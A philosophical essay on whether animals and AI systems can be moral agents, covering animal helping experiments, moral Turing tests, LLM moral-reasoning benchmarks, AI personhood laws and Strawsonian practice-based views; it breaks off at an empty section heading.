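The sceptics' explanation of the dog's guilty look has prevailed. The look is a response to the owner, so it is not evidence that the dog knows what it did. This does not show that dogs never feel guilt. A child who is shouted at for something her brother did may also look guilty, and nobody concludes from this that children have no conscience. Evidence of guilt in dogs will have to come from something other than this expression.

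### What follows if the rats care

Suppose a better experiment gave a rat a comfortable way out, but it stayed to free its soaked companion, and further tests convinced everyone that it did so for the companion's sake. Proponents of the three positions in the debate would still classify the rat differently.

De Waal would count the rat's concern as a building block of morality, and he found others in apes. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie removed it and set it upright in front of her, which de Waal took as a sign that Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it. But de Waal would not call Jakie or the rat a moral being, because he thought morality also requires judging conduct that does not affect oneself.

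Korsgaard would say that the rat's concern is different in kind from morality, because the rat acts on it without asking whether it ought to. More concern would not bring the rat closer to morality in her sense, and neither would the modest self-monitoring that researchers have reported in monkeys and dolphins, which can apparently track their own uncertainty.

Bekoff and Pierce would probably call the rat's behaviour moral, provided it was part of a flexible pattern of social life with norms. They think each species has its own morality, and they conclude that animals are moral agents "within the limited context of their own communities" (quoted in Delon 2024, *Letting Animals Off the Hook*).

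*Animal Morality: What It Means and Why It Matters* (Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst, 2018) argues that preventing an animal that is a moral subject, in Rowlands's sense, from exercising its moral capacities harms it in a way that its suffering does not fully account for. If this is right, a rat that cares about its companion and can never reach it loses something even if it soon calms down. People who keep rats would then have a reason to change how they house them, whether or not a rat can be blamed for what it does.

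### Which replies an experiment can answer

Experiments have clearly advanced the debate where sceptics proposed another cause for the behaviour. Since Horowitz's study, dogs' guilty look no longer counts as evidence of conscience. Claims that monkeys, apes, dogs and crows have a sense of fairness now look doubtful for most of these animals, at least where the claims rest on refused food. The evidence from rats has held up better, because the tests with a separate arena and with a dry companion each weakened the desire for company as an explanation.

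De Waal's reservation concerns what morality requires, but it can also be tested. If he is right that a moral being judges conduct that doesn't affect it, researchers can look for animals that do so. The Stanford entry describes one attempt, in which captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of a chimpanzee killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys. The chimpanzees may have disapproved, or the scene may only have surprised them. A chimpanzee that punished the attacker to its own disadvantage would be better evidence, but the evidence that animals punish on behalf of others is mixed at best. The clearest case is the male cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off larger "client" fish and chases females that bite the client instead. But a bitten client may leave, and the male would then lose his food, so the females' conduct does affect him.

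No experiment on helping could answer Korsgaard. But a sceptic who holds that fairness and concern are irrelevant to moral agency also cannot treat the failure of the capuchin experiments as evidence for her view, since their success would not have been evidence against it. De Waal did list a basic sense of fairness among the building blocks, so the results that Ritov and colleagues published could weaken his case.

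Rowlands thinks animals can act for moral reasons. On his view, an emotion can be a moral reason if it reliably tracks something good or bad, such as a companion's distress, even if the animal cannot think that distress is bad. Experiments can show that an animal's emotions track such things, but not that tracking them is enough to make an emotion a moral reason. Delon notes that much of Rowlands's case consists in shifting the burden of proof onto those who think acting for moral reasons requires reflection.

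### Duane and the price of praise

People who praise animals seldom talk about the unpleasant ones, such as Duane, a wild chimpanzee who killed a female, Lola, when she would not go away with him. Carl Safina, who tells the story, sees it as murder in a frustrated rage, because a male has no reproductive reason to kill a fertile female. He may be right, but Duane may have meant only to hurt her, and a single anecdote cannot settle which. Still, we have no worse evidence for Duane's motive than for that of Binti Jua, the gorilla who carried a fallen boy to the door of her enclosure. An advocate who infers kindness from that one incident therefore has to allow others to infer malice from the killing.

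Bekoff and Pierce can say that Duane did wrong by the standards of chimpanzees. Other chimpanzees might then hold him responsible, if they are able to, while humans should not. This avoids the absurdity of putting him on trial. But if moral judgement applies only within a species, the medal and praise that humans gave Binti Jua for helping a human child were as misplaced as blaming Duane would be.

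Other advocates argue that praise and blame have different conditions. The Stanford entry attributes this view to Delon and to Borchert and Rumana, who point out that a predator usually has no alternative to killing. We can therefore admire an elephant for helping an ailing companion without condemning a lion for eating a zebra. This reasoning applies to the lion but not to Duane, who did not need to eat Lola and could have walked away. Chimpanzees can restrain themselves, and few of us would excuse a man who killed a woman in the same circumstances on the grounds that anger overcame him.

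Some philosophers accept that animals can deserve resentment for acting out of malice or indifference, just as they can deserve gratitude for acting out of concern. Duane was at least indifferent to Lola. Martha Nussbaum holds that a suitably trained dog is to some extent accountable for biting a child, since it can reliably follow rules about good behaviour. Neither view requires anyone to make Duane suffer. The philosopher Eli Shupe suggests that if punishing him seems absurd, the reason may be that wrongdoers don't deserve to suffer, rather than that he did nothing wrong.

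Rowlands avoids the problem by neither praising Binti Jua nor blaming Duane, whatever their motives were. Delon doubts that this position is stable. Many philosophers think that people are responsible for what they do because of the good or ill will behind it, whether or not they reflected. If animals can have such motives, Rowlands needs another reason to excuse them. That reason should not be their lack of reflection, since he rejected reflection as a requirement when he argued that animals can act morally. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many of their advocates say. Rowlands can answer that responsibility requires understanding what one is doing and how to evaluate it, which differs from scrutinising one's motives. This answer is consistent, but he would then have to explain why responsibility requires such understanding when acting on a moral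 reason does not.

Advocates also have a practical reason to prefer examples of kindness. Delon cites research by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, however intelligent or sentient those animals are. He worries that attitudes to coyotes and wolves, which farmers already regard as a nuisance, would get worse if people thought of them as immoral. His worry is a good reason to be careful when talking publicly about wolves, but it isn't evidence that Duane was innocent.

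The best defense of praising an animal without blaming it is that we treat small children similarly. We thank a two-year-old for sharing her biscuit but don't hold it against her in the same way when she snatches one. But we thank her mainly to encourage her to share. That kind of praise would suit Binti Jua, whose trainers had used it when they rewarded her for nursing a doll, but the American Legion seems to have meant its praise as more than encouragement.

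## Artificial systems and the evidence offered for them

Unlike a gorilla, a language model can answer questions about a rescue. If someone asks whether a bystander ought to have climbed in after the boy, it will reply with a judgement and reasons. Some people take such replies as evidence that artificial systems are moral agents, or soon could be. They can also point to the long tasks that language-model agents now carry out, such as working on software for hours, testing the code and changing the plan when a test fails.

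Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes an enormous number of moral judgements, apologies and excuses. A model could therefore produce the signs of moral understanding whether or not it understands anything. Birch, writing about sentience, calls this the "gaming problem". A model's explanations may seem to be better evidence than we have from animals, since a rat that opens a door for its companion cannot tell us why, but the rat did not learn its behaviour from human stories about rescues.

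Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose our credence that a system understands right and wrong is 0.20. A system that understood would give good reasons for its moral judgements 95 per cent of the time, and one that only reproduced patterns in human text would do so 90 per cent of the time. Hearing good reasons then raises our credence only to 0.21. Now suppose that TJ, Semler's extraterrestrial, learned English entirely from engineering manuals and gives the same reasons. Without moral understanding, TJ would rarely manage this, perhaps 5 per cent of the time, because TJ had no moral reasoning to copy. Our credence therefore rises from 0.20 to about 0.83.

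A language model that learns moral talk by copying may still understand it. Children pick up moral talk from other people too, and a model might predict moral text well because training has given it some grasp of what the text is about. The way language models learn is a reason to give their good answers little weight, but it does not show that they understand nothing.

Completing a long task, such as writing a program, is harder to explain as copying, because a program that runs correctly is not just an imitation of one. But completing the task shows at most that the system can pursue a goal, which toddlers and giraffes can also do. It would be more relevant to moral agency if a system gave up an easy way of finishing a task because it would hurt someone, and did so in situations unlike any in its training.

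### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people who questioned it in writing could not tell it from a human. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version in which the conversation is about morality. It appealed partly because the judges would not first have to agree on an ethical theory.

They also saw problems with it. A conversation rewards the ability to state reasons, which matters less than acting well according to some moral theories. A machine could also fail because its answers were recognisably better than a human's. They therefore described a comparative test, in which judges say whether the machine's or the human's response is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human. Even that test might be too easy, since humans often behave badly.

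*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first systematic study to use either test, though it simplified both. In it, 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages about whether an act was wrong, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, had written the other. Participants did not yet know this, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten measures, including fairness, trustworthiness and how virtuous the author seemed. Their ratings did not clearly differ on compassion, emotion or bias.

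The researchers then revealed that a computer had written half the passages and asked participants to pick them out. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it had passed the comparative one. This may be partly because it wrote too well, though participants most often cited its choice of words and the length of its answers. The selection of passages did not favour GPT-4, since the researchers picked the best passages from 68 students but took GPT-4's first answer each time.

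The artificial system's writing beat the undergraduates', which is impressive but very weak evidence of moral agency. A book of well-chosen quotations from moral philosophers might have beaten them too. Participants could not ask a follow-up question, and neither author had to do anything beyond writing.

A more recent experiment shows how hard it is to separate people's opinion of an answer from their opinion of its author. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked 153 people to judge answers to dilemmas from humans and from two versions of GPT-3.5, a model family several years old by then. Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for one version and 71 per cent for the other. In dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models than with the humans. Yet overall they agreed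 less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not one had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. It may be one, but the participants were guessing at the source, and some may have guessed "AI" because they disagreed with the answer.

### Performance and competence

A better test would include cases where copying and understanding lead to different answers. In 2026, a group that included Google DeepMind researchers proposed a roadmap for such tests in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

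The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing moral reasoning in models. Models may have seen the standard test questions and commentary on them, so a good answer may only imitate moral reasoning. Researchers therefore need unfamiliar questions, such as the roadmap's example about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Moral questions also depend on many considerations at once, so researchers should vary each one and check that the answer changes only when it should. For example, the judgment of a lie should depend on whether it is meant to hide a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Lastly, moral norms differ between cultures, and better test questions will not remove that difficulty.

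Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, objects to calling models moral experts because this "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". He doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. The lack of tests is a good reason not to call models competent, but it can't justify his belief that they are incompetent. Their "brittleness" gives him a better reason, since researchers have found models that give opposite answers to the same question in different formats.

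Other papers are more abrupt in denying that language models understand values. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a set of moral dilemmas for testing these models, but before describing it, the paper states that they "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". That may be true, but it is odd to assert it at the start of a test of moral reasoning.

Philosophers wrote the scoring rubrics for MoReBench, which list the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Even the best models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this test was unfair to the models, because a sensible answer does not mention everything relevant. They had models write rubrics themselves. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models included between 84 and 89 per cent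 of the philosophers' points, along with many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

This suggests that models can find the considerations that matter in a dilemma. But a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86 per cent, slightly more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although LLaMA's ordinary answers had scored far worse (54 against 72 per cent). Either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to acquire from text, or the task is too easy to distinguish a good moral reasoner from a poor one. A longer list is also more likely to include any given point. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a rubric mainly shows what a model knows, and that organising the points into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

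Written dilemmas also tend to show the model which facts are morally relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticize most tests for this, for scoring the verdict instead of the reasoning, and for not checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise doubt that existing tests can assess the reasoning a model would need when people rely on its decisions. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tries to address the first problem by adding morally irrelevant noise to cases. In all eight models tested, the noise changed how many relevant features the model listed but had much less effect on their moral content.

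Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reach a much gloomier conclusion by looking at decisions. They put nine leading models in charge of simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors a factory detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may allow a harmful spill. The researchers do not say which choice is right. They ask whether the agent's choices satisfy four conditions:

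1. Rewording the situation does not change the choice.
2. As the stakes rise, the choice may change once, but it does not swing back and forth.
3. The agent chooses much the same way each time it faces the same situation.
4. If everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the agent takes it.

Each model faced 10,500 trials across three jobs, and none behaved coherently in all three. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model chose an option by 99 percentage points. Doing well at one job did not predict doing well at another.

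The 99-point change is the most extreme result from a great many comparisons, and the study has no human group to compare with the models. People are also sensitive to how a dilemma is presented. Still, an engineer who would stop the leak after reading one description, but almost never after reading another with the same facts, would not be responding to the reasons for stopping it. The result counts against the models on any view that requires moral agents to be responsive to reasons.

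Passing would have been much weaker evidence for moral agency than failing was against it. A short program that acts if it finds written permission and otherwise waits could satisfy all four conditions in the factory, and nobody would call it a moral agent. Libert and colleagues accept this kind of point, since they offer the conditions as a minimum. They also note that changing the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words can alter its rate of violations by up to 48 points. It is therefore unclear whether the candidate for moral agency is the trained model or the model with particular settings, tools and instructions. If it is the latter, one model could be part of both a coherent agent and an incoherent one.

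The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. A system can list everything that matters about a leak and still act differently depending on how a message is worded, just as a person can give good advice about drinking and not follow it. The disagreement over criteria for moral agency recurs in the tests themselves. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that tests define moral competence differently and therefore lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

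A model that passed every test of moral competence might still not be a moral agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Most tests use a weaker sense of the term.

### Designers, parents and evolution

Some sceptics think no test could help show that a machine is a moral agent, because machines are made by people. Johnson holds that computers have a kind of intentionality, or directedness at something, but that it derives from the people who design and use them. Designers build a system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users supply the inputs. She concludes that a computer system can matter morally without being a moral agent.

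A machine's training can count as evidence, as a parrot's does when it says "sorry", but training explains a behaviour better the more closely the two match. If a company rewards a model for apologising, that explains an apology for a wrong date better than it explains why an agent in an unforeseen situation refuses to finish a task that would ruin a stranger.

Johnson's claim goes further, since she would exclude a machine whatever it did. To defend this, she would need to show a relevant difference between machines and humans. Evolution gave us many of our moral emotions, and hardly anyone thinks this makes our kindness fake. Johnson can reply that evolution has no intentions, and that the problem is being made for a purpose rather than being shaped. But parents have intentions too. They may plan for years to make a daughter honest, rewarding her for telling the truth and scolding her for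 lying, and if they succeed, the honesty is still her own.

Johnson could answer that parents work on a child who already has wants of her own, whereas designers make the whole system. A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele tests this answer. A goddess who can predict everything that will happen assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, so that the man who grows from it will perform a certain act thirty years later. He grows up normally, thinks about whether to perform the act, and does so. Many people feel that he is not responsible, which gives Johnson some support. But we can imagine a man exactly like him, with the same life and thoughts, whose egg came about in the usual way. If that man is responsible, it is hard to see how a plan neither man knows about could make the difference.

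Perhaps the goddess matters because she controls the particular act. Such control would be a real criterion, and it would sometimes exclude machines. But the developers of a language model have nothing like her control. Presumably no company wanted its model to treat a chemical leak differently after a change of wording, and the researchers had to run thousands of trials to find out that it would. If control is the criterion, we have to investigate how much of a given system's behaviour its makers determine, and the answer could differ between systems. If Johnson would exclude machines however little their makers controlled, her objection makes evidence irrelevant, and she still has to explain why a maker's intention rules out moral agency when a parent's does not.

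### Whether current systems are agents at all

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a more detailed case against moral agency in current AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that these systems are not genuine agents, so they fall short before any question about morality comes up.

Their example of a simple agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting its movements in order to survive. Machine-learning systems, they say, only optimise objectives that somebody else has specified. They describe language models as "fundamentally reactive", responding to prompts without learning from experience as it happens. A fully autonomous agent must also set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options and be able to examine and revise its values. They think current systems do none of this, and that a model that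 produces "I respect myself" has no self-respect.

Some of this describes an older kind of system, such as a chatbot that answers one question and stops, rather than an agent that spends an afternoon on a task, checks its own work and drops an approach that has failed. The agent normally keeps what it learns only in its notes and its record of the conversation, but it is still adapting to its circumstances, as a man with severe amnesia does when he relies on a notebook. The phrase "pre-programmed objectives" is misleading too, because developers design a training process and then have to find out what the resulting model tends to do.

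Other parts of the argument have held up better. A language-model agent usually works on a task that a person gave it. It can criticise its instructions, but its criticism doesn't ordinarily change the training that shaped it. Unlike a bacterium, it doesn't have to keep itself alive.

These remaining differences probably don't show a lack of agency, though. The bacterium did not choose its goal of survival either; natural selection gave it that goal. If having a goal from outside disqualifies a machine, it should also disqualify the bacterium. Formosa and colleagues would probably say that the bacterium's goal is its own because its existence depends on achieving it. This criterion for agency is possible but contested, and under it a machine that did not have to maintain itself would not be an agent, however skilled its planning.

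Some who deny that current artificial systems are moral agents compare them to people whose strongly oppressive upbringings imposed others' values on them. The comparison gives more support to the opposite view. A woman raised in a strict sect may be less autonomous than her neighbours, and we may blame her less for acting on what the sect taught her, but we usually still consider her a moral agent.

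Formosa and colleagues accept that artificial systems could be moral agents of a limited kind. They use a classification by the philosopher James Moor, which they illustrate with toasters. A toaster that burns someone has a moral effect, and a toaster with a warning light has a safety principle built into it, but neither is a moral agent. A toaster that was an "explicit ethical agent" would turn on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. If it could do only this, it would still be too limited to count as a moral agent. But a system that could weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations might, they think, be a moral agent to some degree without being conscious. They also think that only conscious beings can be moral patients, so nobody could wrong an agent that lacked consciousness.

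They expect the most promising route to be a hybrid one, in which a system learns from examples while ethical principles guide its training. Some language models already learn in roughly this way. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model learns from a huge body of text and then from criticising and revising its own answers using written principles. This doesn't make it a moral agent, and its answers may still be what Formosa and colleagues call "sophisticated pattern matching". But since machines of the right general design already exist, someone has to find out whether they deliberate, and the experiment with the chemical leak is a more useful starting point than the definition of agency.

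### Who gets the blame in surveys

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) surveyed 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a chicken, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome, then averaged the two answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

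An adult human scored 94 and a plate scored 9. The AI systems ranged from 23 for a Roomba robot vacuum to 55 for a Tesla with "Full Self-Driving" software. The Tesla's score did not differ significantly from a chimpanzee's, and ChatGPT's was close to a cat's. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation.

These ratings do not match what people think the systems can do. Participants gave Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, the highest score for planning and self-control, but only two other AI systems scored lower for moral agency. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* sets out a theory that people attribute moral qualities to an AI to the extent that they see a mind in it. Ladak and colleagues did find such a connection, but the perceived ability to act and to feel explained only about 11 per cent of the variation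 in moral agency ratings among the AI systems. They suggest that the car may have scored highly because it can kill people. That danger is a good reason to regulate cars carefully, but it has no bearing on whether a car can do wrong.

The questions are also ambiguous. Someone who answers that it would be very wrong for a self-driving car to hit a pedestrian may be thinking of the company that made it. After a further analysis, Ladak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but they recommend asking about makers and owners separately. The plate's score of 9 also suggests that some people were not using the scale to say what can literally be responsible.

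Participants' answers in the moral Turing test were similarly hard to interpret. On average, they thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, but leaned towards holding AI systems responsible for the information they share. They may have thought that responsibility doesn't require consciousness, as Semler argues, or they may just have wanted somebody to be held responsible for bad information.

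Surveys are more useful for estimating the harm a mistake would do. One experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* led some participants to see more of a mind in an AI system that had caused harm. These participants held the AI more responsible, and the company less responsible, than a control group did. People fear that false attribution would have this effect. The evidence for it is thin, since the experiment had only about 100 participants and the researchers tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted. Neither difference would have been significant at the 5 per cent level in the more usual two-sided test.

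### The burden of justifying a machine

Some philosophers use the phrase "burden of proof" for a different demand. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins want machine ethicists, who try to build moral reasoning into machines, to give good reasons for doing so. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think nobody should develop such machines commercially until machine ethicists have given those reasons.

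Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents and find none of them convincing. Machine ethicists say that robots will inevitably face moral situations and that moral reasoning would stop them from doing harm. But a robot lawnmower with a sensor that stops the blade can avoid cutting a child's foot without knowing that injuring children is wrong. Machine ethicists also say that people would trust moral machines more, that such machines might reason better than we do, and that building them would teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that any of this requires putting an artificial moral agent on the market.

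Several machine ethicists and commentators replied in a joint paper, with Adam Poulsen as lead author. They disagreed about the six reasons that van Wynsberghe and Robbins had criticised, but all thought the research valuable. *Making Moral Machines* (2021), by Formosa and Malcolm Ryan, is a fuller reply and argues that we have strong reasons to continue developing moral machines responsibly. Formosa and Ryan would rather ask which kinds of machine are appropriate for which purposes than argue for or against all of them at once. This seems sensible, because a sensor is enough for a lawnmower, but a robot that looks after a confused old man at home may have to decide whether to respect his refusal of medicine, and no designer can list every such situation beforehand.

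Someone could give the good reasons for building artificial moral agents that van Wynsberghe and Robbins demand without showing that any machine is a moral agent. A hospital might have excellent reasons to want a robot that can weigh a patient's wishes against his health, but the robot it buys might only follow rules about consent. And if a company built an artificial moral agent by accident, with no good reason to build one, the machine would still be a moral agent, just as a child is a person whether or not her parents had a good reason to have her.

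The two burdens are easy to confuse because caution supports both. It is reasonable to ask for a justification before anyone makes a new kind of being that might deserve blame, when little is lost by deciding not to make it. Once the being exists, the question is how to treat it. If it asks why nobody will hear its side of a dispute, telling it that it should not have been made does not answer the question.

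### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence (AI) in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising legal personhood in AI and a longer list of things, including plants, bodies of water and the weather.

Legislators in Ohio and Missouri introduced bills in 2025 that went further. Both bills would have declared AI systems non-sentient as well as denying them personhood, and would have made humans responsible for the harm that AI systems cause. The Ohio bill would also have prohibited AI systems from marrying.

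These measures work like the English rule that no child under ten can commit a crime. Even overwhelming evidence that an AI system understood its duties and carried them out would make no difference in an Idaho court.

A law that denies AI systems legal personhood whatever the evidence about them can still be a good law, because legal personhood is not the same as moral agency. Companies have legal personhood because it is useful for them to own property and make contracts. A legislature can therefore refuse it to AI systems because it would not be useful, or because a firm might set up an AI system as a legal person to avoid paying for harm. The worry about liability is reasonable, but making owners and developers liable would address it directly, whether or not an AI system could also be a legal person.

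A declaration that AI systems are not sentient is harder to defend than a rule about who pays for a crash, because sentience is a matter of fact, which a legislature cannot decide by voting. The most charitable reading is that courts should act as if no AI system were sentient, to avoid hearing expensive arguments about it in every case. On that reading, nobody should cite the declaration as evidence of what AI systems are like. Anyone who thought a particular system had become an exception would have to persuade the legislature to change the law, since no judge could act on the evidence.

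## Deciding by participation and practice

Idaho's legislators decided how courts must treat AI systems without first finding out what those systems are like. Some philosophers would likewise start with how people treat one another when deciding what counts as a moral agent. People blamed, thanked and forgave each other long before anyone listed the abilities that moral agency requires. On this practice-focused view, a moral agent is a being that takes part in such exchanges, so we might be able to decide whether a dog, a machine or a company is one without first choosing between Korsgaard's criterion and Semler's.

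### Excusing an act and exempting a being

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) starts from how much people care about each other's attitudes towards them. If someone accidentally treads on our hand while trying to help us, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but we don't resent the accident in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes". They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us. We also feel indignation on behalf of others, and guilt about what we have done.

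We may stop resenting an injury for two different reasons. The first is that the act is excused, as when we learn that the man didn't know what he was doing or was pushed. We still regard him as responsible in general and still expect good will from him. The second is that the person is exempt, as when we say "He's only a child". We then drop the ordinary demand for good will and take what Strawson calls the "objective attitude", treating someone as a case to manage, train or cure. This attitude can include pity, fear and some kinds of love. But he thinks that we cannot quarrel with someone we see only in this way, though we may fight him, and that we can at most pretend to reason with him.

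The distinction between excusing and exempting helps show what people are claiming about animals. People who excuse the chimpanzee Duane because Lola provoked him are already treating him as a moral agent, while those who say "he's only a chimpanzee" are exempting him, and so denying that he is one.

Strawson, writing about human beings, thought that the whole framework of reactive attitudes "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification", because people could not abandon it even if they were given an argument for doing so. But he allowed plenty of criticism within the framework, and whether to exempt dogs or machines from these attitudes is a question within it. His view therefore gives no special reason to keep the current boundary around who is exempt.

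### Dogs that bite too hard

Behdadi extends this approach to canids, the family that includes dogs, wolves and coyotes:

1. A being is a moral agent if it participates in a moral responsibility practice.
2. Canids participate in such practices.
3. So canids are moral agents.

In a moral responsibility practice, members share norms and expect each other to follow them. They react when someone breaks a norm, and the offender can answer with an excuse, an explanation or an apology. Members also exempt some individuals, such as young children.

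The evidence that canids do this comes mainly from play. A dog invites another to play by bowing, with its forelegs down and its hindquarters up. It almost always saves such visual signals for when the other dog is facing it, and otherwise barks or paws to get attention first. Dogs bow more often when play gets rough or when their partner might mistake a move for an attack. Stronger dogs handicap themselves by biting more gently than they could, and may roll onto their backs, which would be reckless if they did not expect their partner to hold back too.

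Some dogs break the rules of play. A dog whose partner bites too hard may stop and cock its head. Dogs avoid or chase off partners who keep hurting them, or who signal play and then attack. Behdadi reports that repeat offenders may also have fewer offspring. Adults are more lenient with young dogs. After a fight, the opponents may make friendly contact, and bystanders may approach the victim.

Behdadi quotes a description of two dogs, Jethro and Zeke. When Jethro bit too hard, Zeke stopped playing, and Jethro bowed, which the observer took as an apology. Dogs cannot state reasons, but people also often protest and apologize without explaining themselves. If someone shoves us in a cafeteria queue, we may say "ouch" and glare, and he may raise his open hands to show that he didn't mean it.

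Interpreting the bow as an apology is the weak point. Jethro would also have bowed to start a game, so perhaps he only wanted Zeke to play again. Researchers could check whether dogs bow more after a hard bite interrupts play than after something else, such as a passing car, interrupts it for just as long. If they don't, the bow is poor evidence of an apology.

Behdadi argues that fear of retaliation doesn't explain why dogs restrain themselves in play, because play seldom turns into a fight even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear. Behdadi concludes that dogs come to care about the norms themselves. This is a good reply to the explanation from fear, but a big dog also has a selfish reason to be gentle, since the small dog will otherwise leave and the game will end. To tell whether dogs care about the norms or only want to keep playing, we would need cases where a dog could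 be rough without losing its playmate.

Behdadi supports the comparison with the "Function Argument". Humans and wolves both live in cooperative groups and need ways to limit conflict. Their practices serve the same function, and Behdadi thinks they do so through the same kinds of mechanism, such as a disposition to internalise norms. The shared function is plausible, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is shared. Bats and beetles both fly with wings, but their wings work very differently. The sceptic disputes precisely the claim that canids internalise norms.

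The sanctions are open to a similar doubt, since a dog that avoids a rough partner may simply dislike being bitten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some researchers therefore accept only punishment by an uninvolved third party as sufficient evidence of a norm. Others think this standard is too strict, because humans punish on behalf of strangers less readily than researchers once thought. Bystanders who comfort a bitten dog show that they noticed its distress, but they are not holding the biter responsible.

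Canids would also need moral norms. Footballers penalise each other for handling the ball, but nobody thinks handling it is morally wrong. The rule against hurting a playmate is the best candidate for a moral norm, so the case for canid moral agency depends largely on it. On present evidence, canids seem to take part in something with several features of a responsibility practice, but whether it is one depends partly on their psychology.

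### Whether taking part requires the disputed abilities

The practice-focused view was meant to avoid disputes about inner abilities, but they are hard to avoid. Swarming Mormon crickets eat those that fail to march. The Stanford entry mentions these crickets as a problem for a broad definition of social norms, which counts any pattern that members of a group maintain through rewards and penalties. Defenders of that definition accept that the crickets have a norm, but hardly anyone would say that a cricket that eats a straggler is holding it morally responsible.

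Behdadi can exclude the crickets because participants must be able to recognise norms, internalise them and respond intelligibly when others object. These are abilities of individuals, so moral agency still depends on what a being can do, but the practice-focused view changes which abilities matter.

Strawson also relies on abilities. He writes that young children are not yet truly capable of holding, or being the objects of, the full range of moral attitudes, and that we take the objective attitude towards a deranged man because we see him as incapacitated for ordinary relationships. Some philosophers read the lecture as saying that to be responsible is to be a fit object of reactive attitudes. Even on that reading, we still have to explain what makes a being fit. Alvarez warns in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'* that some of the lecture's influence has come from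 distortions of its claims.

If abilities didn't matter, we could turn anything into a moral agent by including it in our practices. Medieval courts in Europe tried pigs, rodents and insects. The Stanford entry notes that some scholars think the courts meant these trials as messages to humans and did not sincerely believe that the animals had done wrong. But even if a court did believe this, trying a pig would not have made the pig a participant, because it could not understand or answer the charge.

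The opposite problem affects beings that nobody has included. Semler's extraterrestrial, TJ, lands on Earth having never taken part in any human practice. If moral agency required actual participation, the panel could keep TJ from becoming a moral agent in human society by refusing to deal with TJ, and then justify the refusal by citing TJ's lack of participation. Behdadi (2024), in *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, avoids this by defining moral agency as the competence to participate. This definition is better because a castaway is still a moral agent, but it requires the panel to find out what TJ is competent to do.

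Korsgaard could restate her old objection in these terms by saying that human practices of responsibility involve asking what one ought to do, so dogs' play is a different kind of practice. The disagreement over criteria would then become a disagreement about which practices count. Behdadi concedes that the practice-focused approach is open to dispute, and replies that humans often judge and act automatically and then give reasons that don't match what moved them. Korsgaard can answer that the capacity to reflect is what matters, as a Kantian does about rescuers who act without thinking.

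The approach still helps, because competence in a practice is easier to observe than freedom or consciousness. We can see whether a dog changes its behaviour after a playmate objects, whether it does so in unfamiliar situations, and whether it treats a puppy's offence differently from an adult's.

### Including machines by degrees

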